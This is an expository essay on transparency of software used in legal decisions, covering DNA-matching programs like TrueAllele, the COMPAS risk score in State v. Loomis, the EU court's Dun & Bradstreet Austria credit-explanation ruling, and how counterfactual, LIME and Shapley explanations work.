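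The best answer to the developers is that FST had also passed a validation study, and the office then changed the program. In Pickett's case, the non-profit Upturn pointed out that the version of TrueAllele in question was newer than every study the state cited. According to Murphy (2024), TrueAllele had also never undergone peer review or validation independent of its developers. Eight of the 42 studies in Anderson's case had been peer-reviewed, and Perlin had co-written seven of those eight. Bove found it sufficient that the reviewers were anonymous and independent, but reviewers judge the paper and do not normally rerun the software.

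The two courts also disagreed about which experts had to accept TrueAllele. The New Jersey judges included computer scientists, while Bove held that acceptance among specialists in forensic DNA was enough. Testing seems adequate for deciding whether a program can usually tell contributors from other people, but less adequate for deciding how much weight a particular ratio deserves. Bove described the other programs' results for Anderson's gun as similar to TrueAllele's. The two results in the trillions were similar, but the two in the low thousands hardly were.

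### The skills and the cost

A full inspection draws on at least three fields. A statistician can judge whether the model and its assumptions, such as the drop-out rate, suit the evidence. A software engineer can establish whether the code implements that model by running it, writing tests and studying its change history. A forensic biologist knows how laboratory work distorts a sample and can judge whether the program's assumptions fit the case. For example, most programs assume that the contributors are unrelated. NACDL's *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston* reports that in 2025 a federal court excluded DNA evidence from a comforter that six biological relatives had used, partly because of gaps in what the laboratory could do.

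Few people are trained in biology, statistics and computer science. Adams, who had already reviewed the code of two DNA-matching programs, told the court in Pickett's case that assessing TrueAllele would require consulting specialists in biology and statistics, and that Cybergenetics's ban on email would make this harder. The study of FST had nine authors, including computer scientists, a forensic consultant and staff of two public defence organisations.

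Few defendants can pay for such a team. Perlin's eight and a half years amount to 17,000 hours, or $1.7 million at an assumed $100 an hour. A sensible expert would not read every line, so the real cost should be far lower, but most defendants could not afford even a small fraction of that sum. The dispute also takes time. Nearly four years passed between Pickett's arrest and the appeal ruling. Ellis and Anderson both pleaded guilty, so no jury heard an expert question the software in their cases.

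### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert's methods to be reliable, but it does not clearly apply when someone presents a computer's output without an expert. For example, a police officer might present the result of a facial recognition search they ran without knowing how the system works. The committee that drafts the rules has considered this problem, and proposed Rule 707 would require such output to meet the same standard.

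The committee published a first draft in August 2025 and received more than 70 written comments. Many respondents found the term "machine-generated evidence" too broad. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Judge Furman, 2026) sets out a new version, which the committee prepared in May 2026 and limited to artificial intelligence. The party presenting the output would have to notify the other side and would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional cases, other proof such as convincing validation tests could be enough. Under an accompanying note, judges should consider whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to the system.

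The rule is not in force. *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (Williams, 2026) reports that the committee's parent body sent it back for further study in June 2026. The Justice Department considers the rule unnecessary because it believes Rule 702 already covers such evidence. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* notes that the committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to discuss, among other things, whether the rule is needed. Even if it had been in force, the rule would not have applied to Pickett or Anderson, because an expert testified about TrueAllele in both cases.

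### Ways to supply the missing skills

Courts can arrange an independent review themselves. In 2008 New Jersey's Supreme Court ordered a breathalyser manufacturer to open its code to independent reviewers, who found significant errors. A single review can serve everyone whose case depends on the device. A court in Vienna likewise appointed an expert in a dispute over a credit refusal. But a neutral expert may not search as hard as one who works for the accused, and the judges in Pickett's case thought someone on the defendant's side should do the evaluation.

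Public laboratories could test programs before they are used in court. In 2016 a council of scientific advisers to the US president called for evaluation by groups with no connection to the developers. *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System*, from Clarkson University in New York State, describes such work by a team there. The team's study of FST, done with defence lawyers and forensic experts, is good evidence that independent testing can work, but it was possible only because a judge had released the code. In December 2024 the US standards agency NIST reported that independent assessments of these programs also lacked publicly available data.

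Matthews and colleagues propose that laboratories spending public money favour suppliers who disclose their bug records and internal test results, and reject contracts that forbid outsiders to test the software or publish what they find. Buyers could also require software that processes samples in batches. FST could not do this, so the researchers had to write extra programs to test it. Using public purchasing in this way would shift much of the burden from the defendant to the supplier and the laboratory, and it looks like the most practical of these proposals.

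Officials would then need to know what to ask for. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) presents three-hour training sessions for policymakers, ethics reviewers and engineers. Participants work through realistic cases, identify the problems and choose measures from a prepared list. In early trials, participants struggled to connect the problems they found with the relevant ethical requirements. The course covers AI in general, not forensic software. Training of this length might teach a member of New York's forensic commission to ask whether a program has changed since its validation study, but judging the change would still require someone with Adams's skills.

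## COMPAS and State v. Loomis: a secret risk score at sentencing

Courts have to be transparent. They normally hold hearings in public, judges give reasons for their decisions, and each side can see and answer the evidence against it. These practices are part of the rule of law, the principle that people in power must act under known rules and answer for breaking them. They let the public watch how a judge treats a defendant, an appeal court check the judge's reasoning, and the defendant correct a mistake before it leads to a longer sentence.

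*On the path to the future*, an article on AI regulation, explains that EU law requires an authority's reasons to be clear enough for the person affected to find out whether the decision is wrong and for a court to review it. American law has similar rules for sentencing. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, the state Supreme Court's ruling on a secret risk score, Bradley (2016) notes that a Wisconsin judge who does not explain the reasoning behind a sentence commits a legal error. Bradley also describes a Florida death sentence that rested partly on a confidential report. The US Supreme Court overturned it in 1977 because the defendant "had no opportunity to deny or explain" the information.

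A secret score interferes with each of these practices. People in the public gallery hear that a defendant is "high risk" but cannot find out how the program produced that rating. The judge can cite the score as a reason without being able to explain why it is high, so an appeal court has little to check. The defendant can offer evidence of good character, but cannot show that the program gave too much weight to an old arrest.

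### How the score reached Loomis's sentence

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, believed Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting and charged him with five offences, including recklessly endangering safety. Loomis said he had driven the car only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other three, but the judge could still consider them under the plea agreement.

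Before sentencing, the judge received a report on Loomis with a COMPAS assessment attached. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial program made by Northpointe. By 2018 it had assessed more than a million offenders, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). The program combines information from a person's criminal file with answers from an interview, and rates three risks from one to ten: reoffending before trial, reoffending in general, and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three.

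Wisconsin's corrections department had adopted COMPAS in 2012 to help its staff plan supervision and treatment. The report on Loomis warned against using the scores to decide whether someone should go to prison or for how long. The prosecutor nevertheless presented them as a factor in the sentence, and the judge, Scott Horne, told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. Horne ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to a total of six years in prison and five years of supervision.

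Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing on three due process grounds. He could not check whether the score was accurate, because Northpointe treats the formula as a trade secret. The score described a group of similar people and not him as an individual. It also took his sex into account. An expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the court did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Horne answered that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS.

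### Why the Wisconsin court allowed the score

In July 2016 all seven justices ruled against Loomis. On accuracy, Bradley distinguished his case from the Florida one because Loomis and the judge had seen the same COMPAS report. Loomis could dispute the scores by pointing to other evidence. The report also listed 21 questions with their answers, such as how often police had arrested him (12 times), and he could check the answers for errors.

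Although Loomis could verify 21 answers, he could not check how much they counted in the calculation of his risk scores. The court relied on Northpointe's guide for the claim that the scores depend largely on criminal history. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) cites later research suggesting that they do not depend heavily on it. According to the news organisation ProPublica, COMPAS draws on 137 questions. Some of these are presumably used only for a separate assessment of what help a person needs, but outsiders cannot tell which.

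On the second ground, the court accepted that COMPAS can identify high-risk groups but not high-risk individuals. It reasoned that letting the score decide the sentence would be a problem, but that the score could give the judge a fuller picture of the defendant when considered with other information. The corrections department expects its staff to disagree with the computed risk in about 10% of cases.

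The third ground shows most clearly how secrecy hindered the court, because the justices approved COMPAS's use of sex without knowing how the program used it. Loomis argued that the program counted being male as a risk factor, while the state's lawyers said it used the same assessment for everyone and then compared men with men and women with women. Bradley left this disagreement open and held that including sex made the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not proved that Horne relied on it.

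Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how the program worked and received few answers. Northpointe had offered to submit a brief on the program's accuracy and history, but the court refused without giving a reason. Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record whenever they considered it. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that judges could consider a score but not rely on it.

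Freeman argued in *Algorithmic Injustice* (2016) that the court had failed to protect due process. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. This left the question open for other states, because declining to hear a case is not a judgment on its merits.

### Whether a warning can replace access

The Wisconsin court attached conditions to its approval. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can safely remain in the community. They must also name other factors that independently support the sentence. Any report that includes a COMPAS assessment must carry a written warning with five points:

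- Northpointe has invoked its property rights to withhold how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not individuals.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin's population. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment.
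- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

This information is useful and may stop a judge from treating the score as a scientific fact, but it does not help the judge correct the score. If a black defendant scores eight out of ten, a judge who has read the third point might treat the eight as a six, ignore it or leave it as it is, and nothing in the warning indicates which is right. With the formula, the judge could see, for example, that unemployment had added two points, and disregard them if the defendant had since found a job.

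The warning also leaves out facts that only someone familiar with the calculation would think to include. According to Rudin, COMPAS does not take the seriousness of the current crime into account, and many judges may not know this. A judge who assumes that the score covers it may give it too little weight instead of considering it separately.

A general warning also cannot reveal a typing error. Rudin points out that if staff enter 1% of answers wrongly, more than half of all 130-answer assessments will contain a mistake. If the errors are independent, the figure is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. Many of these mistakes will not change the score, but a defendant who had all the answers and the formula could find out which ones do.

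There is also some evidence that people do not adjust their judgement much when given written facts about risk. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) asked members of the public to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Participants overestimated the risk in groups where reoffending was uncommon, even though the researchers had told them explicitly and repeatedly that it was uncommon. The participants were not judges, and the information concerned defendants rather than flaws in a score, so the result only suggests that Wisconsin's warning might have a limited effect.

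Loomis's own case gives little reason to trust the conditions. Horne had read that the scores should not be used to decide whether to imprison someone, but he cited them when he ruled out probation. The Supreme Court accepted his later assurance that they had made no difference. Horne also said that the scores had "reinforced" what he had concluded from Loomis's record. If COMPAS calculates its scores largely from that record, as the court believed, they only weakly confirm his conclusion, because the same arrests count twice. Only someone with the formula could tell how much the scores and the record overlap. This seems a better argument for access to the formula than the general complaint that it is secret.

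### What ProPublica learned from the results

Two months before the ruling, journalists had tested COMPAS without access to its formula. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how they used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of all 18,610 people Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept only the scores given before trial and matched them with criminal records by name and date of birth. They had two years of rearrest data for 7,214 defendants. They counted scores of one to four as low risk and five to ten as higher risk.

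| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated higher risk, among those not rearrested | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Rated low risk, among those rearrested | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Rearrested, among those rated higher risk | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher-risk. Among those who were rearrested, white defendants were more likely than Black defendants to have been rated low-risk.

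Northpointe objected that ProPublica had inflated the false alarms by counting medium scores as higher risk. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* replied that the gap widened when only high scores counted. On that measure, black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to receive a false high-risk rating. Northpointe also argued that a given score meant about the same for both races, which the bottom row of the table supports.

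Both sides could be right because the two groups had different rearrest rates. In an invented example, COMPAS rates 60 of 100 people in one group as higher risk and 20 of 100 in another. In both groups, police rearrest 60% of the people rated higher risk and 30% of the others, so a given rating corresponds to the same chance of rearrest in either group. But among the people who are not rearrested, COMPAS had rated 24 of 52 (46%) as higher risk in the first group and 8 of 64 (about 13%) in the second. Publishing the formula would not settle which measure of fairness a court should care about.

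ProPublica's data also contained an error. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the data included too many reoffenders, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The correction makes little difference to the first two rows of the table or to overall accuracy, but it affects the third row.

The results could not show what caused the disparity. ProPublica fitted a statistical model to the scores and found that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants with the same age, sex, criminal history and later offences. Rudin objects that this model, which included race, was not a faithful explanation of COMPAS. The program may not use race at all, and may produce the pattern through age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. A model can closely match a program's results while using different information.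 Northpointe told ProPublica that its formula included education and employment, but withheld the calculation that could have resolved the question.

### Lay people and a two-variable model

Northpointe's secret method might still have been worth protecting if its predictions had been unusually accurate. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, tested their accuracy with the Broward County data. They recruited 400 people through an online marketplace for small jobs and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants, giving their sex, age, current charge and number of earlier adult and juvenile offences. Participants predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years, and learned after every answer whether they were right. On average they were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

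Dressel and Farid then trained a simple statistical model on the same information. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*, it was right in 66.6% of cases, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS. A second model that used only age and the number of previous convictions did almost as well.

The comparison with lay people attracted the most attention but is the less secure of the two findings. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, several of whom worked for the administrative office of the federal courts, published a reply. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 participants and got nearly the same result under the original conditions. They then changed the conditions, because judges do not find out immediately whether a prediction was right and usually have to pick the relevant facts out of a long file.

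The difference was greatest for violent crime, for which police rearrested only 11% of the defendants. COMPAS was right in 89% of cases and participants in 60%, or 83% if they received feedback. Someone who predicted that nobody would commit a violent crime would also be right in 89% of cases, so a better test is whether people can pick out those most likely to reoffend. In one dataset from another state, the half that participants rated riskiest included 58% of those who later returned to prison. The figure was 74% for a different commercial tool and 80% for the researchers' own simple model.

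These results are a reason to keep using statistics. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* adds that a valid score can correct the common but mistaken belief that someone who was recently violent will probably be violent again, so a score would sometimes help the defendant. But Lin and colleagues' simple model performed about as well as COMPAS or better, so their results do not support keeping the formula secret.

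### Rudin's argument and the three-rule list

Rudin argues that courts, hospitals and other institutions making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of adding explanations to black boxes. An explanation that always matched the original model would make the original unnecessary. An explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the person receiving it cannot tell whether theirs is one of them.

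Rudin also disputes the belief that an interpretable model must be less accurate. When the data are meaningful facts in a table, such as age and number of arrests, complex and simple methods often perform about equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods differed in performance by at most 1%. The researchers gained far more by using readable results to find mistakes in the data.

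For recidivism, there is a direct comparison. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, a paper Rudin co-wrote, used the Broward County records to train a rule list, a model made of if-then statements that apply in order. The complete model is:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new arrest.
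3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict a new arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no new arrest.

For a woman of 22 with two prior offences, line 1 does not apply because she is a woman, but line 2 does, so the model predicts a new arrest. If one of the offences belongs to someone else with the same name, she can point this out and the prediction changes. Her lawyer can also tell the judge that in two years the same record would lead to the opposite prediction, and ask whether that is a good reason to refuse probation.

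A person might have written this list as a rule of thumb, but a program learned it from data. It looked for the list with the lowest value of

(wrong predictions / number of cases) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is a penalty for length. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least one case in a hundred. The program rules out whole families of lists once it can show that none of them could beat the best one so far. When it finishes, it has proved that no other list made from the same candidate conditions does better by this formula on the training data.

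Angelino and colleagues measured accuracy by dividing 6,907 cases into ten parts and testing the program on each part after training it on the other nine. The rule lists were right in 66.5% of cases and COMPAS in 66.0%. This is practically a tie, and neither is very good. Predicting that nobody would reoffend would be right 54% of the time on these data. With the corrected reoffending rate of 36.2%, that prediction would be right about 64% of the time, nearly as often as COMPAS.

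With 12 arrests on his record, Loomis would almost certainly have met the condition in line 3, so the rule list would probably have given him the same rating. But everyone in court would have known that "high risk" meant more than three prior offences. Horne already knew Loomis's record from the file and had cited it as a separate reason.

COMPAS is an odd example of the black boxes Rudin criticises. Experts designed it from surveys, without standard machine learning, and its documentation suggests that people could follow the calculation if Northpointe released it. Its opacity comes from secrecy, so a court could solve the problem by ordering disclosure, without replacing the model. The rule list matters mainly because it undermines the justification for secrecy, since the public gets no extra accuracy in return for it.

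Rudin thinks the main obstacle to such models is that a company would struggle to charge for a three-line list. She proposes that the law forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Developers could receive a single payment for a model and then release it to the public. A milder version would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. This looks easier to enforce, because a regulator would not have to decide when two models are equally accurate, and buyers could judge whether the difference in accuracy justified the secrecy.

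### Objections to interpretable models

A tie on one county's arrest records does not prove that interpretable models are as accurate as opaque ones elsewhere. *An interpretable machine learning model for diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease* applied the same rule-list method to blood plasma data. The best list was right in 69% of cases, while a model with more rules was right in 79%. Both models were interpretable, so the lower accuracy came from making the list very short. Rudin accepts that neural networks are much better at recognising images, though she expects that researchers can make some of them more interpretable without losing accuracy. The evidence on sentencing favours her view, but a hospital would have to run its own comparison.

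Another objection is that readable models can still give poor explanations. *No silver bullet* argues that people who read the reason for a prediction directly from the model often include conditions that do not matter. For a man of 30 with five prior offences, someone reading down a three-rule list might say that he is not between 18 and 20, is not between 21 and 23, and has more than three prior offences. Only the last condition is needed, since anyone with that record gets the same prediction at any age. This is easy to see with three rules but hard with fifty. The article proposes having a program compute the shortest correct reason, which it can do quickly for rule lists. The objection therefore applies mainly to long models, and it does not support keeping models secret.

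A clear rule can also be unjust. Line 1 predicts that a 19-year-old man with no record will reoffend, while line 4 predicts that a woman of the same age with three prior offences will not. Loomis's complaint about sex would apply to this list too, and the court would have had to say openly whether a man may face a worse prediction than a woman with a longer record. Angelino and colleagues warn that their models are unsuitable for making policy, partly because the formula counts wrongly jailing someone and wrongly releasing someone equally, regardless of how much harm each mistake does.

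Simplicity does not remove racial disparities either. Chicago Policy Review reports that Dressel and Farid's two-variable model had almost the same bias and accuracy as COMPAS. Both predict arrests, which depend on where police patrol and whom they stop as well as on who commits crimes. A readable model makes it easier to see that age and past arrests are producing the disparity, but judges and legislators still have to decide whether that is acceptable.

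### The law in 2025 and 2026

American law on these scores varies by state. When the Wisconsin court ruled, Kentucky already required judges to consider a risk assessment at sentencing, while Indiana's Supreme Court only encouraged it. *Algorithmic fairness* says judges and parole boards have relied increasingly on such scores over the past decade, so the limits set in Loomis do not seem to have discouraged their use.

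In 2019, Idaho passed a law that opens the records behind pretrial risk assessment tools to public inspection and entitles the parties in a criminal case to see how a tool calculated the defendant's score. Developers cannot invoke trade secrecy to prevent this. A similar law covering sentencing would have given Loomis what he asked for. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned predictions of crime based solely on profiling or personality traits, but the ban may well not cover a score that a judge weighs together with other evidence.

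The proposed federal Rule 707 would probably not help a defendant in Loomis's position, because neither the federal rules of evidence nor Wisconsin's apply at sentencing. This helps explain why Pickett won access to DNA-matching software in New Jersey while Loomis lost. Pickett was contesting evidence before a trial, where prosecutors must show that a new scientific method is sound. Loomis had pleaded guilty, and at sentencing a judge may consider information that a jury would not be allowed to hear.

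## A credit refusal in Vienna: what an explanation must tell the person refused

Loomis never learned how COMPAS had calculated his scores, because its maker could keep the formula secret even from the judges. A woman in Vienna had a similar problem with a credit score, though much less was at stake. In her case, the EU's highest court ruled in February 2025 that people have a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. But an explanation that meets the court's standard may still not help someone show that a decision was wrong.

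### The ten-euro contract

A woman whom the court papers call CK wanted to take out or extend a mobile phone contract for 10 euros a month. The operator turned her down because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy enough. The Court of Justice of the European Union describes the dispute that followed in its judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

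CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic of its assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told her. It had given her only a score and a statement that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her.

In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for CK. The agency still disclosed nothing more, and Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough. CK sued again. This time the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to work out exactly what the agency owed her. The expert listed four things as a minimum:

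- the personal data that the agency had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the agency had given CK for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value (for example, if everyone aged 30 to 39 gets the same points for age).

The agency was also to give CK a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

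The Vienna court had good reason to want a check. The score the agency had disclosed to CK showed very good credit standing, but the operator's refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay 10 euros a month. Even a clear explanation of the disclosed score would not have explained the refusal.

### A disputed right

CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data since 2018. Its Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes about someone without meaningful human involvement, if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists the exceptions. A company may automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention,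 express their view and contest the decision. Article 15 also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Scholars disagreed for years about whether these provisions amount to a right to an explanation. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, describes how some saw a full right and others only a limited right to be informed. The phrase "right to an explanation" is absent from the binding articles and appears only in recital 71, part of the preamble, which guides interpretation but creates no rights of its own. Courts tended towards the narrow reading. An appeal court in Amsterdam required a company to disclose only how much each factor counts across all cases. Under that approach, CK might have learned that addresses matter a lot in general, but not whether she was refused the contract because of hers.

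It was also unclear who owed the explanation. A credit agency could say that it only supplied a number and that the phone company or bank made the decision. That company might not know how the agency had calculated the number. The Court of Justice settled this in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It ruled that a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it, which made agencies answerable for such scores.

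### What the Court of Justice required

In CK's case, the Court of Justice of the European Union settled the scholarly dispute in favour of the broader reading. It held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it produced. The judges reasoned from the law's purpose, since people cannot use their right to contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

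The agency must therefore describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and in plain language, so that CK can understand which of her data it used. She must also be able to understand how it used them, according to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the agency from this duty.

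A formula alone does not meet the standard, and neither does a detailed description of every step, because most people could not follow either. The judges suggested that the Vienna court could find it enough for the agency to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, such as "if your income had been 200 euros higher, you would have received the contract".

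The Court also said that if the agency had made a separate assessment for the phone company, CK was entitled to see it and to get an explanation of why it differed from the score she had received.

A company can no longer refuse to answer just because it considers some of the information a trade secret. It must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule that generally denied people access when a trade secret was at stake was therefore unlawful. If the same requirement had applied in Loomis's case, a judge could have examined the COMPAS formula before deciding whether to keep it from him.

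The ruling does less to address the Vienna court's worry that the agency's account might be untrue. CK can understand a short explanation in plain language, but she cannot verify it. With the information on the expert's list, a specialist could have recalculated her score. The judges did not rule out disclosure of the formula, and data protection authorities can demand any information they need. But they have to use that power, and a person who receives a plausible explanation may see no reason to complain to them.

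The Court of Justice only interprets EU law and leaves the dispute to the national courts. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide the required information.

### Changing the inputs: counterfactual explanations

An invented example shows what the common explanation methods can tell someone like CK. Suppose an agency calculates:

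score = 40 + 3 × years at address + 0.01 × monthly income − 15 × missed payments

A bank's scoring system recommends credit for any applicant who scores at least 60. One applicant has lived at her address for 2 years, earns 1,800 euros a month and has 1 missed payment on file. She starts with 40 points, gains 6 for her time at the address and 18 for her income, and loses 15 for the missed payment. Her score is 49, so the bank refuses her.

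This model is interpretable, which makes it useful for checking what the methods do. In practice, people use the methods on models that nobody can read, since all they have to do is feed data into a model and observe the results.

To find a counterfactual explanation, a program creates altered versions of the applicant's data, runs each through the model, and keeps those that reverse the decision. It then reports the one closest to her real data. She is 11 points short, so any of these single changes would be enough:

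- **Years at address:** 11 / 3 is about 3.7, so she would need about 5.7 years instead of 2.
- **Monthly income:** 11 / 0.01 = 1,100, so she would need 2,900 euros instead of 1,800.
- **Missed payments:** with none instead of 1, she would gain 15 points and score 64.

Combinations work too. With 4 years at her address and 2,300 euros a month, she would score exactly 60.

Which of these is closest depends on how the program compares years with euros. A common solution is to divide each change by how much that input typically varies between applicants. If years at address typically vary by 4, income by 800 euros and missed payments by 0.5, the three changes measure 0.9, 1.4 and 2. The explanation would be that she needed to have lived longer at her address. If incomes varied by 1,500 euros instead, the change in income would measure 0.7, and the explanation would be that she earned too little,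 even though her file and the model were the same.

### Measuring the inputs: LIME and Shapley attributions

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is a method from 2016 that fits a simple stand-in model around a single case in four steps:

1. Create many slightly different versions of the applicant's data at random.
2. Run them through the model and record the results.
3. Fit a simple linear formula to these results, giving the most weight to the versions most like the applicant.
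4. Report the numbers in this formula as the influence of each input.

Here LIME would recover the agency's own figures of 3 points per year, 0.01 per euro and −15 per missed payment. With a more complicated model, the result holds only for cases close to the applicant's. Suppose the agency deducts a further 12 points from anyone who has both a missed payment and less than three years at their address. If all of LIME's versions of the applicant have between 1.5 and 2.5 years at the address and either no missed payment or one, the linear formula will show −27 for the missed payment. That is accurate for these versions, but it doesn't show that the extra deduction ends at three years.

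Shapley attributions answer a different question, namely why this applicant scored lower than someone else. They come from a method that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the proceeds of joint work among the people who took part. Many developers calculate them with a tool called SHAP. The calculation starts from a reference case, here the average applicant, who has 5 years at their address, 2,200 euros a month and 0.2 missed payments. This gives a score of 40 + 15 + 22 − 3 = 74. The program then replaces the average values with the applicant's own, one at a time, and notes how much the score changes at each step:

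| Input | Calculation | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Years at address | 3 × (2 − 5) | −9 |
| Monthly income | 0.01 × (1,800 − 2,200) | −4 |
| Missed payments | −15 × (1 − 0.2) | −12 |
| Total | 49 − 74 | −25 |

The attributions always add up to the whole difference. In this model the order in which the inputs are replaced does not matter, because each input counts separately. It would matter with the extra deduction of 12 points, which applies only when the missed payment and the short time at the address are both present. The whole deduction would then be attributed to whichever of the two was replaced second. The method therefore averages the results over every possible order (six for three inputs). Each of the two inputs is replaced after the other in half of the orders, so each gets another −6.

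The choice of reference case also affects the attributions. Suppose the agency compares the applicant with someone who only just qualified, with 4 years at the address, 2,300 euros and 1 missed payment. The attributions are then −6 for the address, −5 for income and 0 for the missed payment, because both people have one. Both sets of numbers are correct, but an agency that published only the second would suggest that the missed payment had not mattered.

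### When the missed payment belongs to someone else

Suppose that the missed payment was another person's and ended up in the applicant's file because the two have the same name. With the correct data, she would have scored 64 and received the loan. None of the three methods can detect the error, because they examine what the model does with the file and don't check whether the file is accurate.

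She may still notice the mistake herself if the explanation happens to include it. If she is told that she would have received the loan with no missed payments, she can reply that she has none. But the explanation might instead be about her address or income, and she would then have no reason to suspect an error. The table of attributions gives her a better chance because it lists every input, although "missed payments: −12" is easy to misread as a general judgement on her record. The entry itself, with a date and the name of the creditor, would alert her, and she does not need an explanation method to see it.

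Huang and Grote (2026) make the same point in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, using the case of a woman whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has the wrong figure for her debts. The counterfactual she receives may not be about debt. They conclude that the bank should simply ask applicants to confirm that its records about them are correct.

The Court of Justice of the European Union pointed out that people can check the data behind a decision under a separate part of Article 15, which gives them the right to see their own personal data. An applicant in this position would do best to ask for both the data and an explanation, so that she can find the false entry in the data and learn from the explanation whether it was serious enough to have caused the refusal.

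### Proof of an error somewhere nearby

People who want to contest a decision often look for something absurd in the explanation. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, give an example from a well-known set of German credit data. A model they trained refused an applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344, but would have accepted the same person if they had asked for 38 more. It makes no sense that asking for more should help. The model was deliberately poor. Its accuracy was 68%, below the 70% it would have achieved by rating everyone a good risk.

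If two people with nearly identical data should get the same decision, a model that refuses one and accepts the other has made a mistake about one of them. The refusal may still have been right, because the mistake may have been accepting the other person.

Freiesleben and colleagues construct a case where this happens. Each applicant has a single value between 0 and 1, which is their true probability of repaying, and the lender wants to accept people from 0.5 upwards. The model instead accepts people between 0.25 and 0.75. It refuses an applicant at 0.2, whose counterfactual is a person just above 0.25. The model should not have accepted that person either, so the explanation reveals a real error, but the applicant gains nothing from it.

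LIME can prove even less. In the same model, the estimated probability of repaying falls as the value rises above 0.5, although it should rise. LIME therefore reports a negative influence for an applicant at 0.6. Correct estimates would rise with the value, so if a falling line fits the estimates near 0.6 well, some of them must be wrong. At 0.55, for example, the model gives a probability of 90% instead of 55%. But it correctly accepts everyone between 0.5 and 0.7, so it has made no wrong decision about anyone near the applicant.

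These results depend on the person's intuition being correct, and often it is not. A lender may rightly accept an 18-year-old and refuse an otherwise identical applicant of 17, who is too young to sign a contract. The paper has no corresponding proof for ordinary Shapley attributions. It suggests that a related version would be even less reliable for this purpose, because its calculation uses data far from the applicant's own.

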